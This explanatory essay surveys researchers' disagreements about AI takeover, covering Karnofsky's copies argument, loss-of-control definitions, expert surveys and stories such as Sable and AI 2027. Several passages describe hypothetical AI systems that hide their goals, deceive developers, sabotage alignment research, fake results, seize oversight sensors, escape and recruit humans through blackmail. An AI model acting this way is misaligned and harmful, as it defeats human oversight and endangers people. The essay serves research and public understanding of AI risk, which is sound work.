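# How AI risk researchers disagree about hostile AI, routes of attack and takeover scenarios

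## What do these researchers agree on, and what is a threat model?

An AI takeover is an event or process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over the future against the will of humans. People have worried about this since the early days of computing, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It is now a research field, with people working on it at AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes. Many of these researchers think that sufficiently capable AI could win a conflict with humanity. They picture that conflict in very different ways, and some expect no open conflict, only a slow handover of control that nobody manages to reverse.

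Bengio and colleagues, who drew on the advice of more than 100 experts, use the term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, they write, AI systems need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting in which they have or can gain the access to do harm. The premise that so many researchers share is only about capability, so someone can accept it and still think that AI systems will never want to fight, or that their makers will keep them in check.

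### The argument that AI could win

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a clear early statement of the premise in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He left the question of motive for later and asked readers to suppose that people, for some odd reason, keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He then asked who would win. By "defeat" he meant that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody.

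One argument for Karnofsky's conclusion relies on AI being far more intelligent than people. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a system that could redesign itself, break into software all over the world, manipulate human psychology, make a fortune quickly, and invent weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to beat any army. It would also plan better than its opponents, so it would not try anything that they could detect and stop. Karnofsky expected many readers to find this convincing, but he did not want his case to depend on it. He instead assumed AI with roughly the abilities of a person and based his argument on how many such AIs there could be.

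Training an AI system (the process that creates it) takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Karnofsky's figures, adapted from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, are 10^30 arithmetic operations to train the first human-level system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. At that rate, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead run some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

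Karnofsky dated this system to around 2036, and his inputs were rough even then, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on them. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be 30 million to start with. Copies that can do skilled work can earn money to rent more hardware, and they can research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thought this could set off a feedback loop and end with billions of AI workers and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

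Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made much the same argument in January 2026, but with earlier dates and faster AI copies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported Amodei's prediction that by about 2027 computing clusters will be large enough to run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed. Amodei compared them to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners which, if it chose to, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He does not think a catastrophe is inevitable, but the premise is not a fringe view, since the head of a leading developer asserts it.

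A large population of AI systems working only over the internet would still need to gain control of physical resources. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could recruit people on Earth through promises, deception or blackmail. Those allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the authorities would see only a human business. AI systems could run at such a site without being shut down, and could earn money, design weapons and set up factories. They might not need the site if they could take over a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. By then, people may also have put AI in charge of many vehicles, robots and military drones. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concedes that the physical world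 could slow all this down, but argues that so much AI labour would probably speed up robotics as well.

Karnofsky granted that the possibility of being shut down is an obstacle for hostile AI, but doubted that it would be enough to stop a large population of AI systems with hidden sites and human helpers. He also thought that keeping the number of AI systems small would not solve the problem, because the world would then have plenty of computing power on which a single escaped system could run copies of itself.

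Karnofsky's answer to another objection is weaker. The objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will hold one another in check. Karnofsky replied that the outcome depends on the total strength of AI relative to the total strength of humans. That is right only if the AI systems side with one another, which his thought experiment assumes. Some people who accept the rest of the argument dispute that assumption.

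### Basic terms

*Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose the ability to steer what happens, whether or not they die. A violent takeover would cause it, and so might what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control gradually weakens.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It can be harmless. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. AI risk researchers are concerned with misalignment in highly capable systems that have long-term goals. 80,000 Hours argues that money, computing power and protection against being switched off help with almost any such goal. A system with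 the wrong goal therefore has a reason to seek them and to expect people to interfere.

*Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Some writers reserve the word for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder, which could be a state, a company or an AI system, to overcome all opposition. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. AI could also do irreparable harm without holding such an advantage, for instance in an attack that destroyed both civilisation and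 the attacker.

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions from laws, policy papers and research for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Some writers tie the term to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The *International AI Safety Report* describes a loss with no clear way to regain control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows for recovery. A bill in the US Senate includes a system that operates beyond its intended scope, which is far less severe than human extinction. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three levels instead of a single definition. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great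 damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. People who disagree about how likely loss of control is may therefore have different levels in mind.

### Who shares the premise

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' public statements into three camps, two of which accept the premise.

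Members of the "dominance" camp expect the first state or company with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that AI will eventually do most of the research needed to improve AI. Progress will then depend on how good a developer's existing AI is, so even a small lead will keep growing. They think the leader could turn this lead into military capabilities, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or defences that make nuclear deterrence useless, and then neutralise every rival with little damage to itself.

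The "extinction" camp expects AI to progress about as fast as the other camp does, and to become about as powerful. Its members think developers will build superintelligence before they know how to make it do what they want, and that it will outmanoeuvre any human effort to restrain it. They expect the result to be human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Amadori and colleagues find no disagreement between the two camps about what an uncontrolled superintelligence could do. The camps differ over whether developers will find a way to control it in time.

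People in the "replacement" camp expect AI to take over some or most human jobs and do them faster and more cheaply, in a world that still has separate states and an economy in which humans take part. They reject the premise that AI will give anyone the means to overpower everyone else.

The grouping is useful but needs some care. Two of its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the other two work at Conjecture, a London AI company. They write that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term also think humanity could not control it without first solving the alignment problem, the technical problem of making AI act on its operators' goals. That claim rests on statements the authors selected, which cannot show how common the view is. Individuals also do not always stay in one group, as the authors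 say. They cite a 2024 essay by Amodei as embodying the replacement doctrine because it describes AI that cures diseases and automates work without upending the political order. But by January 2026, Amodei was writing about a country of geniuses that could take over the world.

People in the extinction camp also disagree about how extinction would happen. Amadori and colleagues place in this camp both people who expect a single system to behave well for a time and then strike suddenly, and people who expect humans to hand over one function after another until none are left. Both groups expect humanity to lose everything, but a government trying to prevent this would have to watch for quite different things in each case.

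### What a threat model contains

A *threat model* is an account of who or what causes a particular harm, how they cause it, and why nobody stops it. *Threat Models (AI)*, an index page on LessWrong, describes it as a story of how a risk plays out. The page lists dozens of attempts at one, dated from 2019 to 2026, and much of the debate takes place on the LessWrong forum.

The page credits its fuller definition to Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind. By Shah's definition in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a threat model combines a *development model*, which explains how people come to build very powerful AI, with a *risk model*, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. Both models have to be about the same AI, a requirement that matters when one applies it to real arguments.

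In the old picture of AI, a machine maximises some quantity and therefore wants power, resources and its own survival. This picture includes a risk model, which suggests remedies such as building systems that do not maximise so hard or having them learn the right goal from human behaviour. But it has no development model, so nobody can tell whether the AI that companies build will resemble it. The prediction that powerful AI will grow out of language models is a plausible development model, but it does not explain what goes wrong, so it does not show what to fix.

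Shah's own attempt combines the two. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example when a pandemic arrives. The AI system adapts competently and continues to have a large effect, but it no longer does what people want. Shah could use this to identify work to do, such as searching for situations in which a system generalises badly, or having it fall back on a safe routine in unfamiliar conditions. But he concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either half.

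In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Shah's colleagues on DeepMind's safety team later reviewed the published threat models and asked which would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, if one happened. In their development model, developers refine a large neural network with human feedback and need few further breakthroughs. In their risk model, faulty feedback and bad generalisation together produce a system that plans towards a goal nobody intended. The system seeks power and hides that it is doing so, and key people fail to understand the warnings. The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest.

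These researchers may agree about the origin of the danger. But the team's outline stops where the system seeks power, and doesn't describe how the system gets that power, against whom, or whether it takes weeks or years. People who share the premise disagree mostly about those later parts of the risk model.

### Where people who share the premise part ways

These researchers disagree about which AI would be the opponent. 80,000 Hours thinks any of three might be capable of disempowering people: a single superintelligence, an army of copies of one roughly human-level system, or a group of different systems that unite against humanity. Humans may be on the same side as the AI. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed replacing the categories of human misuse and AI misalignment with "misaligned coalitions" of people and AI systems that try to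 grab power illegitimately. Ngo argued that which of them is in charge will often not matter for prevention. Where the AI is running matters a good deal, because a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas poses a different problem from one that a major military uses throughout its forces.

The route to takeover is just as unsettled. In Bostrom's scenario, a superintelligence could take over with a new weapon. In Karnofsky's, AI workers could do so through money, human allies and control of other people's computers. If people gradually hand over control, AI systems need not attack anyone.

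How quickly people lose control depends partly on the answers to those questions. In fast scenarios it happens within days to months of a jump in AI capability, and in slow ones over years as AI spreads through the economy and government. A slow scenario can still end abruptly. In Karnofsky's, AI systems behave well for a long time while their numbers grow, then try to take over when they see that they can win.

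Researchers also differ on how people would respond to dangerous AI. A *warning shot* is a visible incident, short of catastrophe, that shows AI to be dangerous and could prompt people to act. Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people would take them seriously enough, and the DeepMind team included an inadequate response in its risk model. According to Bengio and colleagues, other experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it can cause catastrophic harm.

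## How far apart are researchers on the likely scenarios?

Most surveys about AI risk ask how likely a catastrophe is rather than what it would look like. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. The most direct measurement is a survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

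### The 2020 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been the one that happened. Their definition of existential catastrophe covered both human extinction and a future in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of what it could have achieved.

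The question took the catastrophe as given, so it separated what kind of catastrophe people expect from how likely they think one is, which are often confused. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could give identical answers if they expect the same kind of event.

Respondents could choose among five scenarios and "other". Three involve misaligned AI. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, which is slower, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The remaining two are a war between humans, made worse by AI, and deliberate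 misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", but few researchers individually thought the scenarios were about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points wide, depending on the scenario. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20%.

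About 77% of respondents also thought at least one scenario was very unlikely, giving it 5% or less, and 51% did so for at least two. They must have been dismissing different scenarios, because at least half of all respondents gave each scenario about 10% or more. No scenario had a median below 10%.

### Why similar medians can hide disagreement

The mean probabilities for the five named scenarios were between 15 and 18%, which is consistent with both wide disagreement and full agreement among respondents. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each giving 50% to a different option and 10% to each of the other five, every option would have a mean of about 17% and a median of 10%. If everyone had instead given all six options an equal share, the means would again be about 17% and the medians would again be equal, but nobody would disagree. To tell these cases apart, one has to look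 at how far individual answers lie from the average.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did this with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between people's answers and the mean answer. It was between 9 and 18 percentage points for the six options, and 13 for "Superintelligence". To give a sense of scale, they worked out what a completely polarised field would produce. Imagine six equal camps, each certain of its own option. For any one option, a sixth of the people say 100% and the rest say 0%, so the mean is 1/6. The believers are 5/6 away from that mean and everyone else is 1/6 away:

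(1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6) = 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 28%

The observed figures are roughly a third to two thirds of that, so the researchers did disagree, but they were not split into six entirely separate camps. In the milder example, where people give 50% to the scenario they think most likely, the deviation would be about 11 points, which is within the observed range.

A few extreme estimates can raise the deviation a good deal, though, even if most of the others are fairly close together. This probably happened with "Superintelligence". Half of the answers were between 5 and 20%, so a minority with much higher estimates must account for a good part of the 13-point deviation.

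Respondents did not trust their own numbers much either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die. Many of them therefore gave very different estimates without being firmly committed to them. This makes their disagreement milder than the raw probabilities suggest, and one might expect good evidence to shift it.

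The result for "other" is perhaps the most awkward for the field, because the option with the highest median was one that nobody had defined. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Respondents may have been thinking of different scenarios, so the 20% cannot count as support for any particular missing scenario.

Misaligned AI was still the largest single concern, with the median respondent giving the three scenarios about it a combined 50%. But 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since they began working in the field. The surveyors cautioned that this need not mean people found the scenario less believable in itself, because they may have come to think something else would happen first.

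The surveyors acknowledged problems with their survey. The scenarios partly overlapped, so one event could fit several of them. The definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad. One reader pointed out that it technically covered a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The surveyors had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised this. They wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. Sixty of the people they contacted did not reply, so the answers may not represent even the group they set out to measure.

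### What researchers describe in their own words

People who choose from a list can only express disagreements that the list allows for. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) instead interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe and, if so, what the most likely way was. The sample was not random. McLean sought varied opinions and backgrounds, preferred senior people, and chose partly by who was easy to reach.

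Takeover by a misaligned AI system was the most common scenario in the interviews. Seven people accepted it to some degree and two explicitly argued against it. The ten who did not endorse it should not all be counted as opponents, because not every subject came up in every interview. The count shows only that at least seven people held the view and thought it important enough to mention.

Alex Turner was one of the two who objected. Turner pointed out that language models usually understand what someone wants from a few words, whereas the system in older versions of the story often takes instructions too literally, like a genie. Turner thought an AI might still take over, but on a human's orders.

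Some researchers were more worried about outcomes other than takeover. Nora Belrose gave takeover a chance of around 1%, and gave around 5% to a future in which AI concentrates wealth and power so heavily that the inequality becomes permanent. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, described a scenario in which AI systems spread through banking, law and other institutions but can't reliably follow society's rules. People then stop trusting those institutions and withdraw from them, and the economy breaks down in a way that is hard to repair.

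Even people who consider takeover possible sometimes picture different attackers. Adam Gleave argued that a thousand copies of a system no more capable than Gleave could do serious damage, which is close to Karnofsky's argument from numbers. Belrose expected that if a takeover happened, a military AI would carry it out, because it would already have weapons.

Some of the stories also overlap. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems that run their own factories and need very little from humans. Eventually it no longer makes sense for humans to be in charge, and they end up in something like a wildlife preserve. McLean lists this scenario separately from takeover, but another interviewer might have counted it as takeover, since humans lose control for good. The number of people who "believe in takeover" therefore depends partly on how the interviewer classifies such scenarios.

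The interviewees also disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Four thought it likely that progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought it unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from near-normality to superhuman systems running amok in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra, who also saw automated AI research as a critical threshold, expected the transition to take several months to a couple of years.

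As in 2020, many people were unsure what they expected to happen, and McLean often had to push them to say anything concrete. Four leaned towards thinking that events will be too complicated for a simple story. Ngo, who later proposed the idea of misaligned coalitions, told McLean that the line between misalignment and misuse would blur. If so, a survey that makes people choose between the two may show a disagreement that doesn't exist.

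McLean's interviews may understate support for the classic story of sudden takeover, because McLean approached several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but none were available. MIRI is an older AI safety organisation whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the first to describe the superintelligence scenario. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had included MIRI among the organisations they contacted. Everyone McLean interviewed also already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

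### A larger and broader panel

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on AI risks of every kind. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the other experts' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. One purpose of the method is to remove disagreement that comes only from misunderstanding. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

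The team gave the experts a list of 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and environmental damage to AI that pursues its own goals. Each expert could pick the three that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. Dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality both had 21.6%.

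If the panelists had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. About twice that share chose the leading concern, but nearly three quarters of the panel left it out of their top three. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as dispersion rather than consensus. That seems right, although a list of 24 items would spread out almost any group's answers.

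The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, this time only for risks in which they claimed expertise. If nobody took additional precautions, the average estimate was about 21% for dangerous capabilities, the same for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for misalignment. The experts differed sharply over how much probability to put on the worst outcomes. They disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record to base an estimate on. The disagreement persisted after they had read one another's reasoning, so misunderstanding alone is unlikely to explain it.

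The experts' written comments on misalignment suggest that they were not all rating the same event. One expected a growing number of narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or the running of a power grid, with many smaller failures instead of a single disaster. Another expected AI agents capable of sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and thought their misalignment could well go unnoticed until it was too late. Others doubted that AI systems have goals of their own.

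Conversely, two experts who fear the same event could put it under different headings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under weapons or dangerous capabilities. An AI takeover could come under misalignment, dangerous capabilities or the loss of human agency. Experts who fear a takeover might be split among all three, which would make the worry look less common than it is.

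The study is only indirect evidence of how researchers disagree about takeover. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, the panel included risk managers from banks and other large companies, government policymakers, university professors, and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. Many of them may never have accepted that AI could defeat humanity. The study also set a far lower threshold for catastrophe than a takeover, counting anything that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

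The panel also can't show whether researchers have come closer together since 2020, because Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people to suppose a catastrophe had occurred and say what had happened, while Saeri and colleagues asked what worried people over five years. A researcher could sensibly name power centralisation as a concern for the next five years and still think a misaligned superintelligence is the most likely way for humanity to lose everything.

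### Why language models agree more than people do

The closest agreement in any of these studies comes from AI systems. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026 for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers so that the models' answers could be compared with those of 1,321 people. Each model also had to pick the most likely cause from four options and explain its answer. Kauk repeated every query five times and averaged the results.

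The models' median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers were between 3.5 and 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0 to 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Specialists are no more united than AI researchers in general, since AI safety leaders who answered a similar question in February 2026 gave answers from 5 to 95%. Averaging five runs makes the models look somewhat more uniform than single answers would, but it can't explain such a large difference in spread.

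The models also largely agreed about the cause. They named "rogue AI" in 88% of their answers and competitive pressure in 10%, and almost never chose malicious use or failures within organisations. In the 2020 survey, the median researcher left half of the probability for something other than misaligned AI. The two results are hard to compare because researchers in 2020 could divide the probability among several scenarios, whereas a model had to choose one. If a model gave rogue AI 40% and each of the other causes 20%, its answer would still count entirely towards rogue AI.

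Kauk also defined rogue AI broadly. The prompt mentioned flawed objectives, drifting goals, power-seeking and deception, which would cover much of all three misalignment scenarios from 2020. A model's choice of this option leaves open whether one system or many would take over and how long it would take, which are the points on which people who accept the premise tend to differ.

The 241 answers also shouldn't be counted as separate opinions, because language models learn from much of the same text. That text may include the survey question Kauk used and the published answers to it, and 18% of the models' explanations included references to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. When developers train models to behave well, they also shape the opinions those models express. The models' answers have become more alike, too. Their standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released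 before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones.

The models did not agree completely. More expensive ones gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to about 13% at the most expensive. Kauk considers whether the estimates of more capable models reflect information about their own abilities, but the data do not show this. The simpler explanation is that the models reproduce an average of what people have written. Such an average can be very stable even when opinions vary widely, so Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. Someone who gets the same answer from several chatbots has therefore learned very little about how far the experts agree.

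## What does each takeover scenario have to assume?

Each takeover scenario depends on several separate assumptions, some about AI and some about people. In 2021 Sammy Martin and Sam Clarke, who had also worked on the 2020 survey, examined what each of the best-known scenarios assumes. Their method also works for two scenarios published in 2025.

### The stories

The oldest scenario, which most people know from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, assumes that a single AI system quickly becomes able to dominate a world otherwise much like today's. Researchers call this "brain in a box", because the system starts with little more than the computers it runs on. Its developers may have trained it towards a bad goal, such as maximising production, or it may have picked up some arbitrary goal during training. The difference hardly affects the scenario, since either system would seek power and be able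 to take it.

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, described a slower defeat in the second part of "What failure looks like" (2019). In this scenario, companies and governments give AI systems increasingly important work. Training searches for systems that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will do so, because pleasing its overseers is the best way to gain influence while it has little. Developers may therefore end up with many such systems without knowing it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts the world. A few systems stop cooperating, the resulting disruption leads others to do the same, and people never regain control.

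Christiano's later "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (2021) doesn't assume a hidden goal of that kind. Developers train AI systems to produce results that people judge to be good, and at some point faking good results becomes easier than achieving them. For instance, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People notice, add checks and penalise collusion, which works for a while. In the end the systems seize the sensors and records people use to check on them. They kill or disempower everyone who could interfere, because that is the surest way to keep the results looking good forever.

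In Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" story (2019), progress is gradual, but one project buys more hardware, puts more into improving its AI and pulls far ahead. Its AI can then defeat humanity and every rival AI, so it makes no difference whether the rivals' systems are safe.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which contains a new version of the single-system story. Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) summarizes it briefly. An AI called Sable develops a desire to escape and take over. It manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, gets copies of itself out, and creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. Sable uses these to become more intelligent, then pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology until humans can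 no longer live on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable some abilities that AI models did not yet have. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video retelling brought the plot closer to existing systems. In the book, for example, Sable reasons in numerical vectors instead of words, which makes its plans much harder for developers to read.

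Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It tells a detailed story, with dates, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Lifland described the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By early 2027, OpenBrain's AI can do nearly all of the company's programming. China steals the model, which makes the race closer. Each model then helps build the next, and OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

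At first the models flatter people, because training rewards answers that sound good. Later they develop drives nobody intended, and a model called Agent-4 deceives the company. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging alignment research, and someone who has quit leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

AI 2027 has two endings. In the one Lifland and his co-authors thought more likely, the committee votes to race on. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4, and the company and the government let the new system make more and more of their decisions because it is so much better at them. The United States and China end their race by agreeing on a shared AI, but it combines the goals of two misaligned systems. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological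 weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which turns out to work. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a good ending that depended less on luck but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

Agent-4 never escapes, although many people expect a hostile AI to try that first. Lifland argues that the leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so a runaway system would fall behind the ones that stayed. The further it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice it. By staying, Agent-4 gets to advise the most powerful people in the world. Lifland thought escape made more sense for an AI that could not pass its goals on to its successor, since it would lose even if it stayed.

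AI 2027 puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before the killing. The AI waits to be certain that it can run the economy without people. Lifland, a co-author, put the chance that it would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping humans alive would take very little of its resources.

### Four characteristics

Martin and Clarke compared the stories on four characteristics. *Crucial decisions* are identifiable human choices that a takeover depends on, such as releasing a system or responding badly to an accident. *Competitive pressure* is the strength of the incentives to keep using AI despite the danger. *Takeover capability* is what the AI systems must be able to do to take over, given what they already control when they try. *Hackability* is how far people can get by correcting misbehaviour as it appears, for instance by improving oversight or adjusting the training.

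The first four rows of the table give Martin and Clarke's assessments in shortened form. The last two apply the same headings to the stories from 2025.

| Story | Crucial human decisions | Competitive pressure | Capability needed for takeover | How far short-term fixes work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Build the system; release it, unless it escapes | Hardly matters after release | Beat the world from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time |
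| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Automate widely; respond badly to worsening disasters | Strong | Win after some other event has weakened society | Not far |
| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Automate widely; respond to accidents only with patches | Fairly strong, but with real effort to fix errors | Win from a strong position inside the economy | For a while |
| Soft takeoff | Concentrate research in one leading project | A race for the lead | Beat humanity and all rival AI, with a leading project's resources | Not far enough to make the leading AI safe in time |
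| Sable | Build it; give it computers and resources during a pandemic | Desperation for a cure matters more | Hide its aims, escape and engineer a pandemic | Training fails to remove its aims |
| AI 2027 | Race on despite evidence of sabotage; let AI make the decisions | Very strong, between the US and China | Superintelligence, but with the trust of a company and a government | On early models, but not on Agent-4 |

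### How one assumption replaces another

In a fast takeover scenario, AI goes from harmless to unstoppable before anyone can react. People have to make one bad decision, to build the system, and perhaps another, to release it. They don't have to ignore a series of accidents or be bad at fixing the system, because everything happens too fast for repeated accidents or repairs. But the AI has to overcome the whole world before anyone has given it factories, money or weapons. How believable the scenario is depends almost entirely on whether an AI could do that.

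A scenario in which the same events take years can assume far less about what AI is able to do, because companies and governments have time to put it in charge of factories, drones and a good part of the economy. In the extreme case, the AI doesn't need to attack, because people have already handed everything over.

A slow takeover scenario has to assume more about people, though. They have to keep using AI systems for years, even though the systems do not share their goals and some visibly go wrong. Martin and Clarke suggested several reasons why people might do this. AI makes money and gives armies an advantage, so anyone who stops falls behind. The people who profit from it can afford to lobby against regulation. The danger may also be hard to see, because life may be getting better by most measures and some systems may misbehave only after years of use.

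Slow takeover scenarios also have to assume that short-term fixes work moderately well. Each fix works well enough that people trust AI with more, until the systems are too capable to fix. Fixes that always worked would prevent the catastrophe. If they never worked, accidents would pile up while AI was still fairly weak, and people would have a good reason to stop.

Christiano described his later story as a case in which society handles AI more competently than he expected and alignment is somewhat harder than he expected. If people respond better, the technical problem has to be harder for the story to end in disaster.

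Martin and Clarke also invented new stories by changing the assumptions. One story assumes extreme competitive pressure and very poor decisions, which lead to a series of compounding disasters. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone destroys the weapons. After enough of these disasters, a fairly modest AI could take over what is left. In another story, an AI only slightly better than its rivals has one very good trick, such as exceptional skill at manipulation. This AI needs much less capability, but only because the story assumes that society has a weakness one trick can exploit.

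Nobody knows how much capability a takeover would require. In economic terms, anyone who wants to overpower everyone else probably needs a large share of the world's wealth, weapons or computing power. History suggests that less could be enough, because some people who started with almost nothing came to rule large parts of the world. Martin and Clarke give the example of Hitler, who had a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920. But Hitler rose with the help of millions of followers and an existing state, so his case is closer to a slow takeover, in which people give AI its power, than to a takeover by a lone system that starts from nothing.

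Two people can therefore expect the same outcome and disagree about every step leading to it. Both might put the chance of AI takeover at 30%, but one expects the brain in a box scenario and the other expects Christiano's later story. The first may think that people would deal with the danger sensibly if they had time, while the second thinks that they will have time and waste it. Several years of steady progress without a sudden jump should therefore reassure the first person much more than the second.

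It also means that a good objection to one scenario may lower the overall risk by less than it seems to, because another scenario might not need the step that failed. For example, Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI broke the argument into six claims, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) notes that this is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six claims is false. Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for that.

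But this can become an excuse, because someone who answers each objection by switching to another scenario still has to show that the new one is plausible. A slow scenario that doesn't explain well why humans fail to act is no more likely just because a fast one turned out to be implausible.

### DeepMind's common classification

*Threat Model Literature Review*, by the DeepMind safety team that wrote *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorts published threat models by what goes technically wrong and how that leads to catastrophe.

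It distinguished two technical causes. In *specification gaming*, developers give bad feedback during training, rewarding something other than what a competent, well-meaning AI would have done. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the AI meets a situation that training did not cover and competently pursues the wrong goal, like the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be. A threat model can involve both. Catastrophe can come from a misaligned system that seeks power, or from the interaction of many systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off.

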